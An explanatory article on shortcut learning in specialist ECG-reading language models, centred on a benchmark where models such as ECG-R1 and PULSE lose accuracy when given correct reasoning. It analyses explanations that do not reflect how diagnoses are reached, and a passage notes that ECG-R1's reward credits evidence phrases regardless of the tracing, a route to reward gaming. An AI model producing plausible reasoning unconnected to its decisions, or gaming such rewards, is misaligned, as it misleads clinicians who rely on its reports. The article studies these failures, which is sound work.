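# Shortcut learning in specialist medical AI: diagnostic accuracy that collapses when correct reasoning is supplied

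## What a diagnosis score measures, and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gets the right answers by relying on a feature that isn't dependably linked to what its makers want it to recognise. The model scores well while that feature appears with the right answer, and badly once it stops doing so. This is a practical concern in medicine because developers usually train a diagnostic model on the archives of a few hospitals and then deploy it in others.

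One recent suspected case of shortcut learning concerns models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) asked a range of models for a diagnosis, then gave them the correct reasoning and asked again. Most models without special ECG training improved, but the models that specialise in ECGs got worse, some scoring below random guessing. Whether the specialist models had learned a shortcut depends first on what a good diagnosis score establishes, which is less than it seems.

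### How a model learns a diagnosis

Training starts from pairs: a recording, and a label such as "first-degree AV block: yes". The model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, and for any recording it puts out a probability for each possible answer. The training software adjusts those numbers in small steps so as to lower the average penalty over all N pairs:

penalty = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct label | recording)

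A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 receives a penalty of about 0.01 for that case, while one that gives it a probability of 0.01 receives a penalty of about 4.6. This penalty is the only guidance the model gets. The formula has no term for a wave, an interval or a disease, so any property of the recording that helps to predict the label will lower the penalty, whether it is the width of a heartbeat or the typeface in the corner of the printout.

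To test the model, researchers usually shuffle the collection, set part of it aside, train on the rest and count how often the model is right on the part it has never seen. Statisticians call such a test set "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., meaning that its cases come from the same source in the same way as the training cases. The score is a fair estimate of how often the model will be right on further cases from that source, but it doesn't show why the model is right. If the typeface goes with the disease in the training part, it will also go with the disease in the test part, because only the shuffle decided which case went where.

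*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three do well on new pictures with the same layout, so the score doesn't show which one the network is using. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance because the network had gone by position. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule.

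### A hospital mark, with numbers

In an invented example, a researcher collects 1,000 recordings, 500 from patients with a heart disease and 500 from healthy people. The machine on the cardiac ward prints a small mark in the corner of every recording it makes. Most of the patients were recorded on that ward, so the mark appears on 450 of the patients' recordings (90%) and 50 of the healthy people's (10%).

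The rule "mark means disease, no mark means healthy" classifies 450 diseased and 450 healthy cases correctly, which is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The rule scores about 90% again on a test set from the same collection.

Now take the rule to a hospital where the mark has nothing to do with disease. Say a share q of all recordings carries it, sick and healthy alike. The rule is right on q of the sick and on 1 − q of the healthy, so with equal groups its accuracy is

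½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

The rule's accuracy is 50% whatever q is. If the new hospital prints no mark, the rule labels everyone healthy and is still right for half of them. Accuracy can also fall below 50% if the correlation between the mark and the disease reverses. With the mark on 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, it would be 10%. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) illustrates the problem with a correlation that reverses between the training and test data.

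Suppose the recordings also contain a genuine sign of the disease, present in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy at every hospital. A rule based on this sign scores 80% everywhere, so it ranks below the mark on the ordinary test. At the first hospital, the mark shifts the odds of disease by a factor of nine and the sign by a factor of four (assuming the two are independent within each group), so the best rule combining them follows the mark whenever they disagree, and the sign never changes a diagnosis. Including the sign would still lower the training penalty a little by making the predicted probabilities more accurate, so a model might well learn the sign but hardly use it in its diagnoses.

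The mark in this example is made up, but Geirhos and colleagues describe a real pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray. They also give reasons to expect more such cases. The standard penalty puts little pressure on a network to keep learning once it has found a simple predictor, and larger datasets don't remove such predictors, because the added cases contain the coincidences too.

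### Shortcuts, unnamed signs and memorisation

People use "shortcut" for almost anything a model does that a doctor would not, which tends to mix up three different things.

Plain memorisation is the easiest to deal with, because an ordinary test on recordings held out of training catches it. A model that has stored its training recordings along with their answers is perfect on those and guesses on everything else. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting.

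Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on held-out cases from the training source but fails on out-of-distribution data, meaning cases that differ systematically from that source. Müller and Berens emphasize causation, describing a model that exploits something that predicts the label in the training data but is not causally related to the task. The two definitions nearly always pick out the same features. They would differ on a mark that every hospital in the world put on its cardiac patients, which would have no causal bearing on the heart but would predict the label in any test anyone could run. For practical purposes, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but fails when conditions change, because its link to the disease is not the intended one.

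A model could also learn a valid pattern that nobody has described, since disease may alter a tracing in ways that no textbook lists. If the alteration really comes from the disease, the pattern will also hold at the next hospital, so it isn't a shortcut even though nobody intended the model to use it. Geirhos and colleagues allow for this. They write that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and in medicine the aim may be to do better than human readers rather than to copy their rules.

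With the invented numbers from above, and a coin toss wherever the model has nothing to go on:

| What the model relies on | Training cases | New cases, same source | New cases, mark unrelated to disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised recordings | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Hospital mark | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Valid but unnamed sign | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A textbook criterion as strong as the unnamed sign would produce the same figures in the bottom row. So accuracy, even across many hospitals, does not show whether a model went through the steps a cardiologist would write down. The model may instead have learned a signal-to-label pattern, which links the whole recording directly to a diagnosis with no findings in between. Such a pattern can be either a shortcut or sound, so the absence of steps is not enough to show that it is a shortcut.

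### What an ECG shows

A standard ECG usually lasts ten seconds. Electrodes on the limbs and chest pick up small voltages, which the machine combines into twelve traces, called leads, that show the same heartbeats from different angles. Six leads come from the limbs (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) and six from the chest (V1 to V6). Leads I, aVL, V5 and V6 face the left side of the heart and are called lateral leads. V1 and V2 sit on either side of the breastbone. At 100 samples per second, a ten-second recording contains 12 × 1,000 = 12,000 numbers, and a model can use any of them.

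Each normal heartbeat leaves the same sequence of shapes:

- The P wave is a low bump. It appears as electrical activation spreads through the atria, the two upper chambers.
- The QRS complex is the tall, sharp part, and marks the activation of the ventricles, the large lower chambers that do most of the pumping. Q is a downward deflection at its start, R the upward one, and S the downward one after R. Not every lead shows all three.
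- The T wave is a broader bump, as the ventricles recover electrically.

The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and is normally 120 to 200 milliseconds (ms). During this interval, activation starts in the atria and travels to the ventricles, spending much of the time in a relay called the atrioventricular (AV) node. The QRS duration is the time the ventricles take to activate, normally about 80 to 100 ms in an adult.

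A finding is an observable feature of the recording that counts towards a diagnosis. First-degree AV block, in which every beat reaches the ventricles but late, requires only one finding, a PR interval longer than 200 ms. The software that Oh and colleagues wrote to annotate their recordings marks the PR interval as prolonged when it exceeds that limit in most of the detected beats. The limit is one large square on ordinary ECG paper, so a person can check it by eye.

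Complete left bundle branch block takes more work. The left bundle branch is the fast pathway that carries activation to the left ventricle. When it fails, activation has to arrive from the right side through ordinary muscle, which is slow. The QRS complex widens, and because the late activity travels leftwards, the lateral leads show a broad upward wave while V1 and V2 show a deep downward one. The worked example that Oh and colleagues give for this diagnosis runs through four findings in order:

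1. a prolonged QRS duration, which here means more than 120 ms
2. dominant S waves in V1 and V2
3. an entirely upward QRS complex, without a Q wave, in the lateral leads
4. notched R waves in the lateral leads

Other authorities list slightly different criteria. *Cardiac resynchronization considerations in left bundle branch block* summarises the definition that three American heart societies adopted in 2009 and restated in 2018. That definition includes the benchmark's wide QRS complex, notched or slurred R waves and missing Q waves, and adds a delayed R-wave peak and changes to the T wave and the ST segment (the stretch after the QRS complex). It leaves out the S waves in V1 and V2, which the Brazilian guideline, *III SBC Guidelines on the Analysis and Issuance of Electrocardiographic Reports*, includes. How to time a notch or a slur under the American definition is also a matter of judgement.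 Three board-certified internists validated the logic behind the benchmark's list, and these differences don't make it wrong. But it is one of several sensible ways to write down "the correct reasoning" for this diagnosis, and a model could have learned the condition well under a slightly different description.

The two diagnoses also look different on a tracing. First-degree AV block can appear on an otherwise normal tracing and is identified by a measurement. Left bundle branch block changes the shape of nearly every beat in nearly every lead, so a model has far more signal to associate with the label.

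### The four specialist models

The four specialist systems that matter here are all multimodal language models, which accept images or signals as well as text. An encoder turns the image or voltage trace into a series of lists of numbers. Further trained layers convert these lists into a form the language model can use, and the model then writes its reply one word-piece at a time. Training applies the penalty given earlier to each word-piece of the target reply.

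PULSE is a model designed to detect abnormalities and write reports from images of ECG printouts. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024, *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images*) built it by training LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, on more than a million ECG questions and tasks.

GEM takes both the ECG image and the raw signal as input. Lan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built one version on LLaVA-7B and another on PULSE. They wanted the model to tie each diagnosis to measured features such as the PR interval or the QRS duration, so they added 30,000 training examples based on beat-by-beat measurements.

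ECG-R1 (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also accepts both forms of input and works with either one missing. Its developers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on interpretations that follow a fixed six-step protocol. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. The rule gave credit for the right diagnosis and for naming the expected evidence at each step. They put more work into explicit reasoning than the developers of the other three models did.

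OpenTSLM works from the raw signal alone. *OpenTSLM* (2025) describes a family of models, built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, that write out a rationale and then an answer. ECGs are only part of their job, since there are versions for sleep stages and for recognising physical activity. (Other language models wrote much of the explanatory text that all four systems learned from.)

Such systems are language models, although they are often called classifiers because of how people use them. A conventional ECG classifier accepts only a recording and has one output for each diagnosis on its list, so it can't be given a chain of reasoning. A language model gives its diagnosis as text, such as the word "Yes", in reply to a question with a particular wording and set of permitted answers, so researchers can supply the reasoning and ask again. Every score therefore depends on how well the model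 handles the question as well as on what it has learned about hearts.

The benchmark draws on two public archives, PTB-XL from Germany and MIMIC-IV-ECG from a hospital in Boston, and all four specialists trained on material from at least one of them. Oh and colleagues attribute ECG-R1's high initial accuracy to this exposure. A good score on these archives is therefore much closer to a same-source result than to a trial at a new hospital, and a model could also get a good same-source result by relying on a mark in the corner of the page.

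## The test: asking for a diagnosis before and after supplying the correct reasoning

Testing whether correct reasoning helps a model requires a correct chain of reasoning for every recording, which public ECG archives lack. They usually give a diagnosis but leave out the wave boundaries and interval measurements that would justify it. Oh and colleagues wrote software to derive those steps from the raw voltages, then turned the steps into a multiple-choice exam that a model takes one question at a time.

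### From voltages to a diagnosis

The software first outlines the waves with a neural network, which processes each lead separately and gives every point on the trace a probability of being P wave, QRS complex, T wave or flat baseline. Fixed rules then clean up the result. One uses a template to search for P waves the network missed, which matters in severe AV block, where some P waves have no QRS complex after them. Another allows only one T wave per heartbeat, and a third keeps a wave only if it appears at a consistent time in at least 4 of the 12 leads.

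The software then measures the duration of each wave and interval, the height of each peak, the displacement of the ST segment, the shape of each QRS complex and the overall direction of the electrical activity. It compares these measurements with standard limits to obtain findings, such as "prolonged PR interval". Finally, it runs the findings through a logic diagram, a flow chart of questions that confirms or rules out a diagnosis.

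The diagrams cover 17 diagnoses: the three degrees of AV block, four blocks lower in the conduction system, thickening of the left or right ventricle, two kinds of premature beat, and infarction (dead muscle) and ischaemia (muscle short of blood) in three regions each. These labels apply to 56% of the recordings in PTB-XL and 82% of those in MIMIC-IV-ECG. Most diagrams contain several routes. For example, two combinations of findings confirm complete left bundle branch block and four rule it out, while seven routes confirm thickening of the left ventricle.

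Oh and colleagues checked the wave detection on a separate public archive in which experts had marked the waves by hand. The software found essentially every QRS complex. For P waves, its recall (the share of real waves it found) was 0.978 and its precision (the share of its detections that were real) was 0.937. For T waves, both figures were above 0.99. Following an industry recommendation, they counted a boundary as correct if it fell within 150 ms of the expert's mark, but a normal QRS complex lasts only 80 to 100 ms. The check therefore shows that the software finds the waves, but not that it can tell a QRS duration of 110 ms from one of 130 ms, as the 120 ms limit requires. The benchmark relies on people looking at the cases to check the measurements.

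### Choosing and checking the cases

For each diagnosis, Oh and colleagues aimed for 100 positive and 100 negative cases from each archive. They spread the cases as evenly as they could over the routes in the diagram, so that a model couldn't score well by recognising one typical presentation. They kept a recording only if the software's diagnosis agreed with the archive's label. This left 3,084 cases from PTB-XL and 3,359 from MIMIC-IV-ECG, or 6,443 in all. A few recordings are used in more than one case.

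The three internists who had validated the diagrams then examined 147 cases, one for each route in each archive. They checked the chain of findings and the leads, time segments and measured values attached to it. They gave one joint verdict per case, so there is no record of how often they would have disagreed. The researchers reviewed the other 6,300 or so cases themselves under the internists' supervision. When a case failed, they replaced it with another from the same route.

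This makes the answer key easier to defend, but it limits the test to cases where the textbook criteria lead to the label the archive already gave. If a patient has left bundle branch block but the tracing doesn't meet the criteria, the recording never enters the benchmark. A model that had learned a valid sign missing from the textbooks would get no credit for patients whom only that sign identifies.

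### One case, question by question

For a recording that shows complete left bundle branch block with all four findings in the benchmark's worked example, OpenTSLM receives the signal itself, at 100 samples per second, and the other models receive an image of the printout. The same instructions tell every model to act as an expert cardiologist, rely on standard textbook criteria, "finalize your diagnosis only when sufficient evidence exists" and acknowledge when further findings are required.

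The opening question is whether the ECG suggests complete left bundle branch block, yes or no. Whatever the model answers, the examination moves on to the first finding, which takes four steps:

1. **Criterion.** The model picks from a list the criterion that it should evaluate. The right choice is the QRS duration.
2. **Presence.** The model answers whether the QRS duration is prolonged on this recording. It is.
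3. **Grounding.** The model picks the time segment where the wide complex appears, and then the range that contains the measured duration.
4. **Decision.** The model answers whether the findings so far establish the diagnosis. The options are Yes, No and a third option, "further findings are required to confirm the diagnosis".

The third option is correct here because other conditions, such as right bundle branch block, also widen the QRS complex. The next finding is dominant S waves in V1 and V2, for which the model must name only the time segment. For the last two findings, the upward QRS complex without a Q wave and the notched R waves, it must name both the leads and the segment. The fourth finding completes the diagram, so the correct decision changes to Yes. The chain has 19 questions, not counting the opening one.

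The guided version uses the same chain but asks the model only for the final decision. The researchers put the first 18 questions and their correct answers in the prompt and leave the recording attached. In this case, the prompt contains three earlier decisions, each with the third option as the correct answer, followed by a fourth for which the correct answer is Yes (it would be No in a negative case).

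### The scores

Initial accuracy is the share of cases in which the model answers the opening question correctly. Guided accuracy is the share in which it makes the correct final decision after reading the supplied reasoning. Both scores use the same recordings, so the difference between them should show how the reasoning affects accuracy.

Completion is the share of cases in which the model gets through the whole chain by itself. Under the hard version, the first wrong answer ends the attempt, which is severe for a long chain. If a model were right 95% of the time on each question, and its errors were independent, it would complete the 19-question left bundle branch block case about 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹). Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative, since it tests decision-making as well as perception and grounding, and they also report a more lenient soft version.

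Depth measures how far the model gets with each finding, on a scale from 0 to 4. Each of the four steps is worth one point, and the grounding point is divided equally among its parts. The first error stops the scoring for that finding. The researchers then insert the correct answers into the prompt and move to the next finding, so one failure doesn't spoil the rest of the case. They give this hypothetical example for left bundle branch block:

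| Finding | Criterion | Presence | Grounding | Decision | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged QRS duration | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | not reached | 2.5 |
| Dominant S waves in V1 and V2 | 1 | 1 | 1/1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Upward QRS without Q wave, lateral leads | 1 | 0 | not reached | not reached | 1.0 |
| Notched R waves, lateral leads | 1 | 1 | 0/2 | not reached | 2.0 |

For the first finding, the model picked the right time segment but the wrong range of values, which earned half a point. The depth for the case is

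(2.5 + 4.0 + 1.0 + 2.0) / 4 = 2.375

In the full benchmark, the researchers pool the scores of all findings and then average them. A left bundle branch block case like this one contributes four scores and a first-degree AV block case only one, so diagnoses with long chains have more influence on the average.

### The chest X-ray test behind the design

The test's design comes from *CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers. It tested 12 models on 1,200 chest X-ray cases, 100 for each of 12 tasks. There, too, the researchers wrote software to derive the correct steps from the images. To decide whether a heart is enlarged, for example, the software outlines the heart and lungs, divides the width of the heart by the width of the chest, and checks whether the ratio exceeds 0.5.

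Each X-ray case also opens with a direct question, but the model can answer "I don't know". If it gives a diagnosis, it then has to reconstruct its reasoning by choosing the criterion, identifying the relevant structures, working out the measurement and deciding again. If it answers "I don't know", or rejects a criterion the experts propose, it gets guidance instead. It still has to recognise the structures, but is then given marked landmarks with their coordinates, an explanation of the calculation and the threshold to apply. If it succeeds with this guidance, it has to diagnose a new case without help.

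The strongest model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, completed 17.03% of the unguided chains and 55.81% of the guided ones. These figures are statistically adjusted for the number of attempts. Ten of the other 11 models also completed more chains with guidance. The exception was RadVLM, a radiology model, which went from 0.64% to zero. On the new case after guidance, Gemini-2.5-Pro completed no chains. Lee and colleagues conclude that including the method in the prompt is not enough for a model to learn it, and that the main obstacle is finding the right structures on the image.

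Neither comparison is between fully equivalent tasks. The guided path has three stages instead of four and reveals much of the answer. The new case is drawn from those the model had earlier failed to complete or declined to answer, so this selection partly explains a low score on it. Still, guidance generally helped while the model had access to it, and nothing in these results looks like an accurate model getting worse after help.

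Oh and colleagues kept the X-ray test's software-made answer key, opening question, chain of steps, and ideas of completion and depth. The main change is that a model in the ECG test receives the steps already completed and has one decision left, whereas a guided model in the X-ray test still does the steps itself. They also give the reasoning for every case, including those a model has already diagnosed correctly, so every model has scores from before and after on the same cases. Since only one decision is left, one would expect every model to improve.

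### Which models improved and which got worse

Oh and colleagues tested 19 models, counting different sizes and versions separately. This selection uses the figures from the revised version of their paper:

| Model | PTB-XL initial | PTB-XL guided | MIMIC-IV-ECG initial | MIMIC-IV-ECG guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Specialist models* | | | | |
| ECG-R1-RL (8B) | 85.86% | 22.60% | 80.41% | 23.01% |
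| PULSE (7B) | 81.36% | 34.50% | 72.22% | 29.06% |
| GEM (7B) | 84.40% | 67.28% | 76.45% | 58.29% |
| OpenTSLM (3B) | 54.15% | 37.06% | 51.56% | 35.52% |
| *General models* | | | | |
| Hulu-Med (32B) | 57.13% | 99.29% | 51.56% | 97.02% |
| MedGemma (4B) | 51.43% | 32.85% | 49.57% | 30.37% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 53.70% | 87.48% | 53.50% | 86.90% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.72% | 91.96% | 57.84% | 91.22% |
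| GPT-5.2 | 67.67% | 85.73% | 64.22% | 83.42% |
| *Random answers* | 49.65% | 33.70% | 49.67% | 32.63% |

(B stands for billions of adjustable numbers, and RL marks the version of ECG-R1 after reinforcement learning. Hulu-Med and MedGemma are medical models that handle many kinds of image and text.)

ECG-R1-RL had the highest initial accuracy on both archives. When it was given the correct reasoning steps, its accuracy on PTB-XL fell by more than 63 percentage points, to well below random guessing. Hulu-Med 32B improved from little better than guessing to almost perfect. Every specialist model got worse on both archives, while 13 of the 14 general models improved.

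The random baseline falls from about 50% to about 33% because the opening question has two possible answers and the final one has three. PTB-XL contributes 1,707 negative cases and 1,377 positive ones, so a model that always answered No would score 55.35% on either question, and one that always answered Yes would score 44.65%. A model that always chose the third option would score zero on the final question, because the supplied reasoning is always complete and that option is never correct. A score of 22.60% therefore can't come from a model that gives the same answer every time.

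These baselines change how some of the rows should be interpreted. OpenTSLM drops from 54% to 37% and MedGemma 4B from 51% to 33%, roughly what a model would score by guessing both times. Neither drop shows a loss of diagnostic skill, because neither model had much to begin with. Oh and colleagues report that the smallest models often wrote irrelevant or repetitive replies during the long exchanges, which may fully explain their scores. But size alone doesn't determine the result, since the newer MedGemma-1.5, also a 4B model, reached 84.40% guided accuracy on PTB-XL.

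That leaves PULSE and ECG-R1 as the clear cases of models that diagnose well until their accuracy collapses. GEM loses about 17 or 18 points on each archive but stays far above guessing, so specialist training doesn't always lead to a collapse. The kind of training data doesn't easily explain the difference either. Jin and colleagues wrote about as many examples for ECG-R1 as Lan and colleagues did for GEM. Both groups drew on MIMIC-IV-ECG and aimed to tie diagnoses to measurements. Yet GEM has the highest guided accuracy of the specialists and ECG-R1 has the lowest.

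One difference is the form of the replies. Every example Jin and colleagues wrote ended its six fixed steps with a short summary and then the diagnosis. The later reinforcement learning, on 3,948 examples, barely changed either score. On PTB-XL, initial accuracy rose from 85.38% to 85.86% and guided accuracy from 21.60% to 22.60%.

The most informative comparison may be between ECG-R1 and Qwen3-VL 8B, the open model from which Jin and colleagues built it. When the correct reasoning is supplied, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on PTB-XL rises from 53.70% to 87.48%, while ECG-R1-RL's falls from 85.86% to 22.60%. The underlying model could evidently use the steps under this same protocol, so the problem arose during the specialist training. The two scores don't show whether that training damaged the model's ability to reason about ECGs, its ability to handle this sort of question, or both.

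### Very few complete chains

All the models do badly when they work through the steps alone. Gemini-3-Flash has the best hard completion on PTB-XL, at 6.84%, followed by ECG-R1-RL at 6.42%. Hulu-Med 32B completes only 2.89%, despite its 99.29% guided accuracy. Random answers complete 0.24%. Gemini-3-Flash rises to 11.28% under soft completion, but each specialist model gains less than one percentage point. Two physicians who took the same examination completed far more chains, so the questions are answerable.

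Most models have an average depth between 1 and 2, against 0.32 for random answers. Oh and colleagues take this to mean that the models know which criterion to evaluate but fail to find the evidence in the recording. The average alone can't establish this, because a mixture of complete successes and complete failures could also produce a depth of 2. Their breakdown by question type supports it better. On a subset of 73 PTB-XL cases, ECG-R1-RL chose the right criterion 85.2% of the time and correctly judged whether a finding was present 73.1% of the time, but it picked the right time segment in only 25.7% of attempts and the right range of values in 29.9%.

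Badly chosen answer options might have caused some of these failures, so Oh and colleagues also had three models write out the time intervals and measurements. They accepted an interval if it overlapped a correct one for at least half of the total time the two covered. For example, if the correct interval ran from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds, an answer of 2.2 to 3.2 would pass, because the two overlap for 0.8 of the 1.2 seconds they cover. Hard completion fell slightly, from 6.42% to 5.84% for ECG-R1-RL on PTB-XL, so the multiple-choice format did not cause the models' poor grounding.

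### How much weight the numbers can bear

Oh and colleagues ran each model once and report no error bars, citing the cost of repeated runs. They set the models to give their most probable reply each time, which removes one source of variation but doesn't show how much the scores depend on the choice of cases or the wording of the prompt. The usual formula gives a rough idea of the first. For an accuracy p measured on n independent cases, the 95% margin is

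1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p near one third and n = 3,084, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. PULSE's guided accuracy is therefore indistinguishable from guessing on PTB-XL but below guessing on MIMIC-IV-ECG. ECG-R1's score is below guessing on both archives by more than sampling error can explain. Initial and guided accuracy for the same model changed by up to 2.8 points between the first and revised versions of the paper, so gaps of one or two points between models deserve little attention.

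Some diagnoses included in the totals also have very few positive cases. PTB-XL supplied only 3 positive cases of second-degree AV block, 9 of third-degree AV block, 31 of left posterior fascicular block (a block in one division of the left bundle branch) and 34 of right ventricular thickening. With three positives, one changed answer moves the accuracy on them by 33 percentage points. The collapse in the overall score doesn't depend on these diagnoses, but they provide little evidence about whether it affects some heart conditions more than others.

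Oh and colleagues removed borderline recordings to keep the answer key beyond dispute. The results therefore don't show how the models behave when the evidence is truly incomplete, which is when a doctor would have most reason to ask for further findings. The completion score also penalises a habit of experienced doctors. Oh and colleagues point out that a clinician who sees one unmistakable finding may confirm the diagnosis without checking the rest, which counts as a failure under the hard rule.

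## First view: the models learned to match patterns, not to reason

In the first version of the benchmark paper, from March 2026, Oh and colleagues concluded that accuracy collapses because the specialist models have learned to rely on a superficial pattern linking the global signal directly to a high-level diagnosis. On this view, ECG-R1 identifies left bundle branch block from the overall look of the signal. It can write about a prolonged QRS duration, but it doesn't use the duration to reach the diagnosis, so being given the correct value doesn't help it.

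### The argument

The case for this conclusion has two premises:

1. A model that reaches a diagnosis by way of findings will be at least as accurate with the correct findings in front of it as when it has to look for them.
2. PULSE and ECG-R1 are far less accurate with the correct findings in front of them.
3. Therefore, PULSE and ECG-R1 don't reach their diagnoses by way of findings.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the second premise is a measurement. The first one carries the weight.

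A little algebra shows why it is plausible. Suppose a model does work by way of findings, and gets all of them right in a share r of cases. Let d be its accuracy when the findings are right, and e its accuracy when at least one is wrong. Then

initial accuracy = r × d + (1 − r) × e

Supplying the correct findings makes r equal to 1, so guided accuracy equals d. Initial accuracy can be higher than d only if e is greater than d, which would mean that the model diagnoses better from wrong findings than from right ones. For ECG-R1 on PTB-XL, d would be 0.226 and initial accuracy is 0.859. To produce those two figures, the model would have to get its findings wrong in more than 80% of cases and still diagnose at least 85% of those cases correctly, which would mean that it isn't using its findings.

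The algebra depends on d being the same in both settings. This requires the model to understand the final question as well as it understood the opening one, handle a much longer prompt, and accept the supplied steps as facts about the recording. A model could diagnose from findings and still fail the guided question for one of these reasons, and the revised version of the paper attributes much of the collapse to the unfamiliar third option. So the first premise is reliable only for a model that can handle the format.

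Some evidence for this view is independent of the final question. On the subset of 73 cases, ECG-R1-RL judged correctly whether a finding was present 73.1% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all four findings right in about 29% of left bundle branch block cases like the worked example (0.731⁴). Yet its initial accuracy on PTB-XL means it must recognise at least 68% of the positive cases, even if it made no mistakes on the negative ones. The comparison is rough, because some diagnoses need fewer than four findings, but it suggests that the model often gets the diagnosis without the findings.

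A direct link from signal to diagnosis can be sound, so none of this shows that the pattern is superficial. Oh and colleagues base their suspicion on the text the models learned from.

### Explanations written from the answer

Oh and colleagues object that the language models that write the training explanations typically get the diagnosis and a machine-generated report but never the recording. An explanation written this way can contain nothing about the recording that the report left out. In symbols,

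p(explanation | recording, report) = p(explanation | report)

During training, the specialist model has to predict the explanation word by word. Once it has inferred what the report would say, processing the tracing again can't improve its predictions. The simplest solution is to identify the diagnosis from the tracing as a whole and then output the textbook paragraph that goes with it.

The four specialists fit this description to different degrees:

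| Model | Who wrote the explanations | What the writer worked from | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Mainly clinical reports | About 1.2 million |
| OpenTSLM | GPT-4o | A plot of the signal and the correct answer | Most of a set of 240,000 on ECGs (the rest were for validation and testing) |
| GEM | GPT-4o | Measurements of each heartbeat | 30,000, plus PULSE's data |
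| ECG-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Measurements of each heartbeat and a textbook protocol | 30,000, plus PULSE's data |

PULSE fits this view best. Liu and colleagues had Llama 3 score the generated questions and answers on criteria such as relevance and clarity, and human experts reviewed those with low scores. A clear, relevant explanation could pass that check even if it had the physiology backwards, and at least one did. Lan and colleagues reprint a PULSE training answer that gives the right label with a wrong reason. It correctly picks left axis deviation, meaning that the heart's electrical activity points further left than normal, but says that the QRS complex is mainly negative in lead I and positive in lead II, when the criterion is the reverse.

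The criticism that the writer never saw the signal doesn't apply to OpenTSLM, because GPT-4o received a plot of it. But GPT-4o was also given the correct answer and asked for a rationale leading to it, so it could write a suitable one without being able to read the plot. It probably couldn't read many of the plots. Lan and colleagues report that on a test drawn from ECG-QA, which also supplied OpenTSLM's ECG questions, GPT-4o answered only 35.2% of questions correctly, compared with 16.2% for random answers.

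For GEM, software extracted 14 series of measurements from each lead, such as the QRS duration of every beat, and GPT-4o wrote its interpretation from them. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the results sometimes differ from a cardiologist's reading. In one case, GPT-4o found no sign of ischaemia, but the cardiologist suspected it in the chest leads.

Jin and colleagues criticize GEM's data much as Oh and colleagues criticize the whole field. They argue that a language model given only measurements and asked to explain them will fall back on imperfectly learned knowledge and invent causal links. For ECG-R1, they used the same measuring software but added a protocol from a textbook chapter on reading ECGs. The protocol goes through rhythm, conduction, chamber enlargement, signs of infarction, and electrolytes, with numerical limits and conditions to rule out.

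This is a good reply to the criticism of the data. A patient's QRS duration can't be deduced from the name of the disease, so the equation above no longer holds, and a model has to get some information from the recording to predict it. Four licensed cardiologists also rated interpretations of 100 test cases. They gave ECG-R1 an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy and GEM 3.89.

Sound data don't guarantee that the model learned to use them, however. Both GEM and ECG-R1 also trained on PULSE's data, and the examples with measurements make up only about 2.5% of GEM's training conversations. The reward that Jin and colleagues used in reinforcement learning is also easier to earn than it sounds. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked out up to three short evidence phrases from each of the six steps in a reference explanation, and the score for a step was

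phrases that appear in the model's text / phrases picked from the reference

A model would earn credit for a phrase like "wide QRS complex" whether or not it had found one on the tracing. DeepSeek chose the phrases for their relevance to the diagnosis, so a model that already had the diagnosis could guess many of them.

The ranking of the models doesn't support a simple explanation based on data either. If the data's distance from the recording caused the collapse, PULSE should have the lowest guided accuracy, but ECG-R1 does.

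### Who graded the explanations

Developers might have found poor explanations earlier if they had tested for them, but they mostly had a language model compare each explanation with a reference text. Oh and colleagues point out that the reference is often machine-written too, and that the grading model does not use the ECG. This method can measure whether an explanation is fluent and medically plausible, but not whether it is true of the patient.

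GPT-4o wrote GEM's training explanations and also graded its output. For ECG-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the training explanations, chose the phrases that earned rewards, and graded the finished model. It gave ECG-R1 80.57 out of 100 for grounding in ECG features, compared with 65.34 for GEM. But Lan and colleagues base that score on whether an interpretation refers to actual features, such as the PR interval, rather than generic terms. In the benchmark, which counts wrong measurements as errors, ECG-R1 chose the correct range of values in only 29.9% of attempts.

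Jin and colleagues had a second language model, GLM-5, repeat the grading. This guards against one grader's bias toward its own style, though not against mistakes in the reference. The cardiologists' ratings are better evidence, but they cover 100 cases and don't show whether the written reasoning produced the diagnosis.

### Accuracy can rise while the reasoning gets worse

In chain-of-thought distillation, a smaller model learns from the written reasoning of a larger one. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the smaller model's reasoning on text-only questions from US medical licensing exams. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on solutions written by DeepSeek-V3.2, and compared its solutions to 1,273 new questions before and after training. They then split these solutions into steps and used another language model,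 Kimi-K2.6, to check the steps for factual errors. They gave Kimi the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, and instructed it to ignore tone and fluency.

| Model | Correct answers | Steps with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 74.7% | 30.6% |
| After training on a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B | 78.8% | 41.1% |
| After training on DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.4% | 50.3% |
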